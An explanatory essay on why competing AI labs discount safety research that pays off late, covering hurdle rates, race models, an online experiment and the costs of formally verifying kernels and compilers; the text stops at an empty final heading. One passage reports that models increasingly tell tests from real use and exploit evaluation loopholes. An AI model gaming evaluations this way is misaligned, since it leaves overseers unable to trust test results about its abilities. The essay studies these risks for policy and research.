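# Safety research that pays off late: how competing AI labs discount it, and what has protected such work

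## What is long-horizon safety research, and how does discounting value it?

Long-horizon safety research is AI safety work that delivers most of its risk reduction years after it is funded. It includes formal verification (machine-checked mathematical proof that software or hardware meets a stated specification), interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations) and secure compute (chips, data centres and procedures that stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or altering models). Such projects can take most of a decade to reduce any risk, so funders have to judge now how much a benefit that far off is worth.

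Long-horizon safety research is often funded by frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and money they spend on slow safety work cannot go into the next model. Economists typically use discounting to weigh late benefits against present costs. They also have an argument, about sixty years older than frontier labs, for why private firms fund less research than society would want.

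### Fast and slow safety work

Much of the safety work at frontier labs pays off within one product cycle, the time between one major model release and the next. A filter blocks harmful requests from the day the lab switches it on. Monitoring software flags misuse while customers are using the model. Before a launch, the lab tests the model for dangerous abilities and decides which safeguards to add. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2025 in which the tests, the decision and the safeguards all came within a single launch. Several companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

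Fast work of this kind provides less assurance, meaning evidence strong enough to justify relying on a system. A filter that stopped every attack in a lab's test set may still miss the next one. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a lab could miss a dangerous ability before release. A proof about the surrounding software, or a sound account of what the model is computing, would give the lab grounds for confidence that don't depend on the model behaving the same way outside tests. Extending either to a whole frontier system would take years, during which the products on sale may get no safer.

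The line between fast and slow research is loose. Business likewise has no standard definition of a firm's "time horizon", according to the National Academies' *Time Horizons and Technology Investments* (1992). Here, research counts as fast or slow depending on when its main benefit arrives, whatever the field. An interpretability tool that catches a fault in this month's model is fast work, even if the same team spends the rest of its time on a theory that nobody will be able to use for eight years.

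### Present value and hurdle rates

Suppose a project costs 10 today and yields a benefit of 40 after eight years, with nothing in between. The unit could be millions of dollars, with the harm avoided converted into money. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which someone marks down a future benefit to find its value today, its present value. Under continuous discounting the markdown accrues at every instant instead of once a year, and a benefit *B* that arrives after *T* years has the present value

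PV = *B* × e^(−*rT*)

where *r* is the discount rate and e is about 2.718. At 3% a year the exponent is −0.24, and the 40 is worth about 31.5 today. The table sets this slow project beside a quick one that also costs 10 but yields 15 after a single year.

| Discount rate | Value today of 40 in eight years | Net of the cost of 10 | Value today of 15 in one year | Net of the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
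| 3% | 31.5 | +21.5 | 14.6 | +4.6 |
| 15% | 12.0 | +2.0 | 12.9 | +2.9 |
| 35% | 2.4 | −7.6 | 10.6 | +0.6 |

The slow project is worth doing only at discount rates below about 17.3%, the break-even rate at which 40 × e^(−8*r*) equals 10 (*r* = ln(4)/8). The quick project ranks above it at any rate higher than about 14%. At 15%, shown in the middle row, the slow project is therefore still worth doing but ranks second. If a lab has a fixed safety budget, it can drop slow work that it agrees is worthwhile because something quicker ranks higher.

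Delay reduces a benefit's present value much faster at high discount rates. The value halves with every 23 years of waiting at 3%, and with every two years at 35%.

Some firms use a cruder test, the payback period, which is the time a project takes to repay its cost. Here that is eight years, because the project yields no benefits sooner. A manager who insists on payback within three years would reject the project whether it yielded 40 or 400.

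More often, large firms set a hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return they demand before they fund a project. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) treat "hurdle rate" and "discount rate" as two names for one number, because a firm that discounts future benefits at 15% a year will fund the projects that return more than 15% a year and reject the rest. Textbooks advise firms to set this number equal to their cost of capital, the return their lenders and shareholders require, but firms tend to set it higher. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected figures for 3,000 firms from transcripts of managers' calls with analysts. Discount rates averaged 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, and most firms revised theirs less than once in five years.

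The 15% row is realistic. Fukui, Gormsen and Huber's slides for *Sticky Discount Rates* quote the software company Intuit, which told analysts in 2014 that its hurdle rate was 15% and its cost of capital was about 9 or 9.5%. Discounting at Intuit's hurdle rate instead of 9.5% lowers the present value of the 40 from about 18.7 to 12.

A high discount rate can be correct. The break-even figure of 17.3% means that 10 invested elsewhere at that return would also grow to 40 in eight years. If a lab knows of another safety project, or a series of quick ones, that reliably returns 20% a year, the same 10 would grow to about 49.5, so even a lab that cared only about safety should refuse the slow project. Some slow projects are also bad. The technology may change so much that the result doesn't apply to any system still in use, or the danger may arrive in year five, which would make a defence finished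 in year eight useless against it at any discount rate.

Firms also have more ordinary reasons for setting high discount rates. Gormsen and Huber found that many firms raise the rate to cover overhead, such as head-office administration, that their project forecasts omit. Managers on the calls also defended stable rates as a check on empire building, the habit of expanding a business for its own sake. The gap between discount rate and cost of capital is wider at firms that face little competition, since a firm under pressure from rivals cannot hold out for unusually high returns for long. A high discount rate is therefore poor evidence that a firm is in a race.

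### Four reasons to turn a slow project down

The most ordinary reason to discount is time preference. People would rather have a benefit sooner, and money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. Governments, charities and monopolists all discount for this reason, though at different rates. The 3% in the example represents the rate of a patient public funder.

Uncertainty about success is another. If the project has a 25% chance of success, its expected benefit is 10 rather than 40, which at 3% is worth 7.9 today, less than the cost. The project needs about a 32% chance of success to break even at that rate, and below that society has as much reason as the firm to refuse it. Firms often account for this uncertainty by adding a few points to the hurdle rate, which is convenient but biased against slow work. Ten extra points cut the value of a benefit by 55% over eight years and by 80% over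 sixteen, even if the only uncertainty is whether an experiment in the first year will succeed.

A firm may also turn down a project because much of the benefit goes to others. The captured share is the part of a project's total benefit that goes to the firm that paid for it, and a spillover is a benefit that goes to anyone else. Suppose success is certain but the firm captures only a quarter of the benefit. Its benefit is again 10, worth 7.9 today, so it again says no. The firm's calculation is the same as for the long-shot project, but here the other 30 would certainly have gone to other people. Society loses a project that is worth 31.5 today and would have cost 10.

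Lastly, the firm may fear that a rival will overtake it before year eight and leave it too weak to use the result, so it discounts any late result further.

Competitive discounting is the discount a firm applies to late benefits, on top of any it would apply anyway, because rivals may overtake it or share the gain before those benefits arrive. A lab with no competitors, whose work affected nobody else, would still have to account for time preference and the chance of failure, but not for spillovers or the risk of being overtaken. One cannot infer the size of the competitive discount from a low research budget alone.

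### Why firms underfund research even without a race

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private firms alone would fund too little basic research, which seeks understanding without a specific product in mind. Its results are unpredictable and useful in many places. "Successful basic research projects very often have practical value in many fields," he wrote (quoted in Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, *Back to Basics*, 2019). A firm that sells in one or two of those fields collects only a small part of the value. Nelson made an exception for firms with a broad technological base. The chemical company Du Pont could pay for Wallace Carothers's open-ended work on polymers, which led to nylon, because almost any advance in chemistry was likely to be useful to it. *Apresentação*, Albuquerque's 2008 introduction to a reprint of the paper,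 draws out the further point that a firm may see strong demand for an invention and still be right not to pursue it, because with the science as it stands the expected cost exceeds the expected revenue. Someone has to supply the missing science first. Nelson thought universities were the natural home for basic research because they have reason to publish quickly.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached the same conclusion with a more general argument. Research is risky, and firms cannot fully insure against its failure, because a fully insured firm would have little reason to succeed. Research produces information, which costs almost nothing to pass on, so society does best when everyone can use it free, but then nobody earns anything by producing it. Buyers also cannot judge information without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they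 have no need to pay. Patents help only in part. In Arrow's example, tests showing that one metal is heat-resistant prompt another inventor to examine related metals, and no workable patent law could require payment for that hint. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to other people's research, and he argued that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to finance part of it.

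Safety research can suffer from this in two ways. First, a method for explaining or verifying models is knowledge, which leaks to other labs in the ways Arrow described. Second, a safer model also protects many people who are not the lab's customers and never pay for that protection. Secrecy can help the lab capture more of the value of its knowledge, but it doesn't make those people pay. It can also reduce the total benefit, because a lab that keeps a verification tool to itself leaves every other lab's systems as risky as before.

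In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of the argument he and Arrow had made around 1960, but thought they had made research look too tidy by treating uncertainty as something to which an investor could attach probabilities. In many real cases, the people involved had not even imagined the path that events took. This is a problem for the calculations above, where a 32% chance of success separates a good project from a bad one, because nobody can tell 32% from 20%. Nelson also came to think that explaining universities merely as a remedy for market failure was distorting, since they have purposes and traditions of their own.

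The argument is only that firms pay for less basic research than they would if they could keep all the benefits. They do pay for some, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives several motives, such as tracking scientific advances and understanding what rivals are doing.

In some conditions firms even spend too much on research. A firm may redesign a product mainly to take a competitor's customers, though buyers gain little from the change. Several firms may chase one large prize, each ignoring how its own entry lowers the others' chances. Or they may race, because launching six months ahead of a competitor can be worth far more to the firm than to the public. The National Research Council judged that underinvestment still wins out overall, but it expected rivalry to overfund some areas and neglect others. Akcigit and colleagues reached a similar view with a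 model fitted to French firms. In the model, firms do too much applied research and too little basic research, and their decisions leave out 68% of basic research's spillovers across industries. If frontier labs behave the same way, a race could raise their total research spending and still leave slow safety work underfunded.

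## How does competition lower the value of late benefits?

Both parts of competitive discounting, the risk that a rival overtakes the lab and the loss of benefits to others, fit into the present-value formula. This version is an illustration with invented numbers:

value to the firm = *s* × *B* × e^(−(*r* + *h*)*T*)

As before, *B* is the benefit, *T* the years until it arrives and *r* the discount rate. The captured share is *s*. The new term, *h*, is the displacement hazard. A hazard is the chance per month or year that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here, the event is a rival overtaking the lab for good. If *h* is constant, a lab has a probability of e^(−*hT*) of still being in contention after *T* years, so *h* works like an addition to the discount rate.

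The slow project costs 10 and yields 40 after eight years. That benefit is worth 31.5 today to a patient funder. A lab with a displacement hazard of 20% a year has about a 20% chance of lasting the eight years, so the benefit is worth about 6.4 to the lab today. If the lab also captures only a third of the benefit, that falls to about 2.1. The table compares this project with the quick one, which also costs 10.

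| Value today, at a 3% discount rate | 40 in eight years | 15 in one year |
|---|---|---|
| No competition, full benefit captured | 31.5 | 14.6 |
| With a 20% yearly displacement hazard | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| With the same hazard and a one-third captured share | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The displacement hazard alone pushes the slow project's value below its cost of 10 but leaves the quick one worth doing, so it gives a lab a reason to drop slow work first. A low captured share cuts the value of both projects by the same proportion, which discourages safety work in general. If the lab captured everything, the slow project would break even at a displacement hazard of about 14.3% a year. With a one-third share, it would break even at 0.6%, and hardly any firm in a contested market could count on a hazard that low.

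Nobody knows the right value of *h* for a frontier lab, and the formula crudely treats displacement as total and permanent. The research organisation RAND describes two views of how valuable an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would be. In the first view, rivals invest and imitate, so leads erode. A lab that falls behind in year three might then lead again by year eight, and the formula would overstate its loss. In the second view, a leader could make its advantage permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would bring complete domination over the losers. They write mainly about countries, but a lab that shared their doubt would also have less reason to discount late results.

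### Deadlines

A deadline can reduce the value of a late benefit to zero, which a discount rate never does. If the next five years decide which company leads and whether AI stays under human control, a result due in year eight can't affect either outcome. It may still be useful afterwards if the lab and its customers still exist.

The deadline lowers the value of late research for a patient public funder too, not only for a lab. Racing can bring that deadline forward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave the world less time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and would divert resources from safety work. A project that would have finished in time under slower development then misses the deadline, and its value falls for society as well as for the lab.

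### Gan's model of the race

Economists were modelling patent races by the late 1970s. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Gan (2026) goes further in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* by quantifying each force that makes a lab hurry.

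The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to customers. The danger of a catastrophe rises with capability and speed, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts that danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each stage better protected, but spends longer exposed at each one. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If none occurs, every lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as that business. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the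 prize.

The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards. At 1% a month, it reaches 0.12 after a year, which is about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, and gives it in percent, so a *V* of 1% means a fall of 0.01. Suppose one of *N* equally advanced labs considers finishing a month later.

1. Its own models carry only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*.
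2. Waiting costs it *r*, now a monthly discount rate, because its payoff arrives later. It also loses ground in the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff. In general this cost is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half.
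3. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying through by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

If a common rule delayed every lab by a month, the industry would get all of *V* and no lab's odds would change. Together, the labs would accept the delay whenever *V* was at least *r*.

In the baseline, *r* is 0.25% a month. A racing lab's hurdle includes 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% because the lab ignores the harm its speed does to the other two labs, and 7.5% for the contest. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table also includes a case in which a lottery awards the prize, so speed doesn't affect a lab's chance of winning.

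| Who sets the pace | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A three-year safety project would finish well within the 69 months, but a year and a half after the end of an 18-month race. The eight-year project would finish too late in both cases, unless someone started it years before takeoff began.

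The 8.3% hurdle is the reduction in hazard that a lab demands in return for one month of delay, so a safety project that delays nothing doesn't have to clear it. The hurdle is not a discount rate on research. If it were, it would come to about 99% a year and make the 40 in eight years worth almost nothing. Gan's labs discount money at only 3% a year, the same rate as the patient funder in the example.

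By the same arithmetic, if a safety project takes computing power or staff away from capability research, delays one lab by a month and protects only that lab's own models, it must cut their cumulative hazard by about 0.083 to be worth the delay. If the lab shares the result and all three labs' models become safer by the same amount, a cut of about 0.028 is enough, because a catastrophe at a rival would destroy this lab too. For this kind of danger, sharing a safety result raises the lab's own return, whereas a firm usually loses by giving away ordinary research.

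### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan assumed that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and set *κ* so that they would choose exactly that share, rather than measuring how fast labs race. At the resulting speed, the value of a month in the model is 8.3%. Subtracting the 0.75 points explained by discounting and ignored harm leaves 7.5 points for the contest. Those 7.5 points are therefore not evidence that real contests are this intense. They do support the claim that if labs face danger on this scale and still put half their computing power into capability research, impatience and disregard for other labs are not enough to explain that choice.

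The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, or 6.9 times the common rule's. The calibration fails below about 11.8%, because discounting and ignored harm alone would push labs past the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers put the median chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though those estimates, unlike Gan's, do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

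Competition and labs' failure to count all the hazard they create amplify each other, so no single percentage is competition's true share of the risk. The share depends on which of the two is removed first. Removing competition first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If labs first start counting all the hazard they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing competition after that supplies only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% when the assumed danger is 25%.

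Two simplifications matter more for long-horizon research. First, Gan's labs never decide how much safety research to fund, because the model fixes it at 5%. Letting them choose would not help much, since serving customers earns them nothing in this model and they would move the computing power used for customers into safety. (Gan treats the split between customers and research in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).) Second, the model assumes that the danger ends when takeoff ends, so a safety result that arrives a month too late is worth nothing. The model explains why a lab would hurry, but the conclusion that slow research would be underfunded is an inference from that.

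### Safer labs may race faster

Better safety makes speed less dangerous, so labs in Gan's model speed up. If each month of safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and speed stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Across all the improvements of this kind that Gan tested, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

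Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% has a similar effect. Racing labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance is 4.1%. Gan therefore expects safety audits, such as those in September's White House accord, to lower risk without slowing anyone down.

This is a loss to society as well as to the lab. If a race cancelled 30% of the slow project's benefit, the 40 would become 28, worth about 22 today at a 3% discount rate. A public funder should still pay 10 for the project, but it should not count on the full benefit of 40.

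Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a steady rate that neither controls, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can develop no faster than safety advances. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that stays level with safety gives up less growth.

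The two results are compatible. In Gan's model, labs trade some of the extra safety for speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms also develop faster when safety improves, but along a path with no risk. Whether safety research that pays off late would slow a race or speed it up therefore depends partly on whether labs can hold each other to a limit. That is harder when firms keep new models private for a while before releasing them, because a firm that exceeds the limit can build a lead before its rival notices.

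In this model, patient firms are also more likely to hold back if the hazard keeps rising during a race, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages. A lab with a high discount rate is then more likely to race, and racing gives it further reason to discount late results.

### Does the number of rivals matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to the question of safety funding, because it models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect a net loss from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may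 as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. A safety subsidy that a lab can spend as it likes could therefore help in a small market and do harm in a crowded one.

In Gan's baseline, too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. In the earlier *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), by contrast, the danger appears once there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. A second competitor increases the danger in both models, but the effect of a fourth or fifth differs, so assuming that the displacement hazard simply rises with the number of labs would be a guess.

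The models also differ on what one careful lab can achieve. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms slow down when a competitor credibly commits to safety. In Gan's baseline, if one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, which achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Lab leaders also seem to doubt that one lab can achieve much alone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements make the speakers look good without committing them to anything.

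### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In every round each player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points. A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that erased everything they had earned in the task. This risk rose with the number of times they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

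The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, would predict unsafe play, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

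The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which only the player themselves had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Every group also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. No option had late benefits, so the results are relevant to the temptation to cut corners in a race but hardly at all to long-horizon research.

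### Will customers pay for safety?

Competition might also push labs towards safety, since safety can attract customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking loses the agency money or damages its reputation. The agencies spend more on preventing such errors than would maximise their joint profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others. The provider may still underinvest in safety, because its fees recover only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies.

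Tsoy's result covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In the main model, the provider's customers compete with each other, but the provider has no rival lab. The result is a good reason to expect labs to fund filters and better training, but it gives little reason to expect them to fund work whose benefit arrives in eight years or whose main beneficiaries never buy anything. Slow safety research is aimed largely at harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms have less incentive to prevent such harm.

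Customers also have to be able to tell which product is safer. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that at present they mostly can't, and that companies' unverified disclosures do little to help. Insurers might provide this information. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a growing AI insurance market, with both start-ups and established firms such as Munich Re, in which an insurer's willingness to cover a product signals its quality. Once a verified system or a secure data centre exists, a lab could then charge more for it, provided the buyer would otherwise bear some of the risk it removes.

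That would raise the captured share, but even if customers paid for the entire benefit, the slow project in the example would be worth 6.4 to a lab with a 20% displacement hazard, less than its cost. Customers would also have to bring the hazard below about 14% a year, for instance by staying with the lab because of its safety record. Alternatively, they could pay for usable results along the way, so that less of the return depended on year eight.

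## Why does verified software infrastructure pay off late?

Formal verification benefits its funders before the proof is complete, because people who try to prove that a program works find bugs in it. But its main benefit, a guarantee that no bug of a given kind remains, comes only when the proof is complete. The first large proofs took teams of specialists years. AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce, though it has helped less with deciding what to prove.

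### From specification to proof

Verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) gives a small example from a plotting library that was cutting off parts of its charts. The program must draw a box around a set of points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the box and every side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an enormous box would pass.

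Programmers then write the code, and someone proves that it meets the specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. The proof is a long chain of small logical steps, and a program called a proof assistant checks each one. It rejects any wrong step, whether a person or a program proposed it.

The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything that runs on top of it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three layers: an abstract specification of what the kernel does, a more detailed executable specification, and 8,700 lines of C code. They proved that each of the last two does only what the one before it allows, so many properties proved of the abstract specification also hold for the C code.

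Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, facts that must hold before and after every operation, such as "every back link in this list points to the right entry". An invariant is safe only if no operation in the kernel can break it, so a single unproved function can leave the whole guarantee without a proof. The bugs were found before the guarantee was complete. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and verification exposed another 144.

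When the code changes, the proof has to change with it. Klein and colleagues took a day to add a system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a week to repair the proof. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months, and re-verifying the kernel took another 1.5 to 2 person-years. Because larger changes took so much work, verification suited small components that rarely change, and little of the software at a frontier lab is like that.

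### What a proof leaves out

Every proof rests on assumptions about what it doesn't cover. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, but a chip that doesn't behave as documented can still invalidate it.

Researchers can test such assumptions but not prove them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small teaching kernel, against a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. They used 77 test cases to compare the model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Some of these forced them to change the model and redo parts of the proof.

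The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software. In one program for encrypted remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The specification didn't include the order of the fields, so every proof still succeeded. The two computers appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed against a standard implementation. Proofs of what a program computes also miss timing leaks, which let an attacker infer a secret from how long the program takes to run.

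Neural networks are harder to verify. Engineers could prove that their software multiplies a model's weights correctly, but this wouldn't show whether the model's answers are safe. Nobody has a logical specification of "does not help anyone build a weapon" that covers every prompt, and training doesn't produce the documented structure that the seL4 team used to find invariants.

### Why the first verified kernel loses money

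The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Around nine of those went into tools, libraries and formal languages that other projects could reuse, and eleven into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

| Person-years | Kernel | Proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel, no proof | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| seL4 | 2.2 | 20 | 22.2 |
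| Next verified kernel, same method | about 2 | 6 | 8 |

The figure for an ordinary kernel comes from a cost-estimating program, and the last row is the team's own forecast. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the kernel and its proof took about 25 person-years in total.

Suppose customers would pay the equivalent of ten extra person-years for a verified kernel, a figure invented for illustration. seL4 took 18.2 more person-years than an ordinary kernel, so the first project loses 8.2. Each later one takes four more than an ordinary kernel and gains six. If a firm builds one every five years and discounts at 3%, it recovers its loss by the third kernel. At 15%, the hurdle rate that Intuit reported, it never does, because all the later gains, continued forever, are worth only about 5.4 person-years today. The break-even rate is about 11%.

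This also assumes that the same firm builds all the later kernels. If a rival uses the published tools to build the next one, the rival gets the gain of six and the first firm keeps the loss. Competing firms therefore discount this kind of work twice, because its reusable part brings benefits late and is also the part that others can most easily share.

Some customers already pay heavily for assurance. A strict security certification costs $10,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb, or $87 million for a kernel the size of seL4. Even the first proof looks cheap by comparison, although a buyer who legally needs the certificate cannot use a proof instead. seL4 later ran on an autonomous helicopter in a US military research programme.

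### CompCert and the random programs

Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, are a good test of whether proofs prevent bugs in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which the team built to generate random C programs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

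CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does. According to testers quoted on the seL4 project's website, CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. Its development version of early 2011 was the only compiler in which their testing tool, Csmith, could find no wrong translations, even after about six years of processor time.

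The gap later narrowed. Regehr, one of the testers, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and found no problems, but the same programs exposed only one wrong translation in GCC, a widely used ordinary compiler. Another million, run a few weeks later with different settings, exposed no bugs in CompCert, GCC or Clang. Years of bug reports from Csmith had probably helped the ordinary compilers catch up. CompCert's proof also covers programs that no random generator would produce, so the test understates its advantage. Still, a firm that had paid for a verified compiler as a selling point would have lost much of its measurable lead to competitors using random testing, which is cheaper than proof.

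### What could an AI lab verify?

Much of the software that protects a frontier lab's models is ordinary code whose purpose engineers can state exactly. Access control, an obvious candidate for verification, should let a program reach only the files and memory that its permissions allow. A proof that it does so would not stop an administrator from granting the wrong permissions.

Sandboxes, which confine untrusted programs, are another example. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that xv6 stays intact whatever program runs in its sandbox, and that the program can change files only through those already open to it. A lab could use such a guarantee when it lets an AI agent run code that nobody has reviewed. However, the proof doesn't show that one program cannot leak data to another, an assurance that a lab guarding its model weights would badly want.

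A lab would want to prove that a machine installs only correctly signed software updates, and that a power cut during installation leaves either the complete old version or the complete new one. The xv6 proof establishes a similar all-or-nothing property for changes to the file system.

Verification is furthest along in cryptography, because published standards supply much of the specification. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes machine-checked proofs for the company's production library, where one missing bounds check can make a sound design insecure. Such proofs show that code implements an algorithm, but not that the algorithm is hard to break.

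Most of the remaining software is too large or changes too often to verify. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions. A lab also depends on drivers for its AI chips and on training software that its staff revise constantly. The lab could move its most sensitive functions into small verified components, but it would have to rebuild other systems around them, which adds to the delay even after the proof is finished.

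### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to extend this kind of assurance to AI systems themselves. A developer would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee could be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm. Developers would have to supply the guarantee themselves for systems above some level of risk or capability. According to the proposal, these systems could still compete with AI that has no such guarantee.

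The world model is the weakest part. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 35 discrepancies when modelling a computer, even though engineers had designed and documented it. Proving that a chatbot's chemistry advice will hurt nobody would require modelling both chemistry and the people who read the advice. If the model omitted one dangerous reaction, the advice could be lethal even though the proof was valid. "Harm" also needs a definition precise enough for a proof assistant, and people disagree about what it should include.

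The proposal can tolerate a world model that allows for more outcomes than can really happen, because the proof gets harder but remains sound. Engineers already have usable models of some machines and industrial processes. A separate program could also check each action that an AI system proposes, so nobody would have to prove anything about the network's weights. The proposal is therefore plausible for a robot in a fenced-off area or a controller in a factory. For the general assistants that frontier labs sell, the world model and the specification do not yet exist, and no one can say how many years they would take to develop.

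### What AI has done to the cost of proofs

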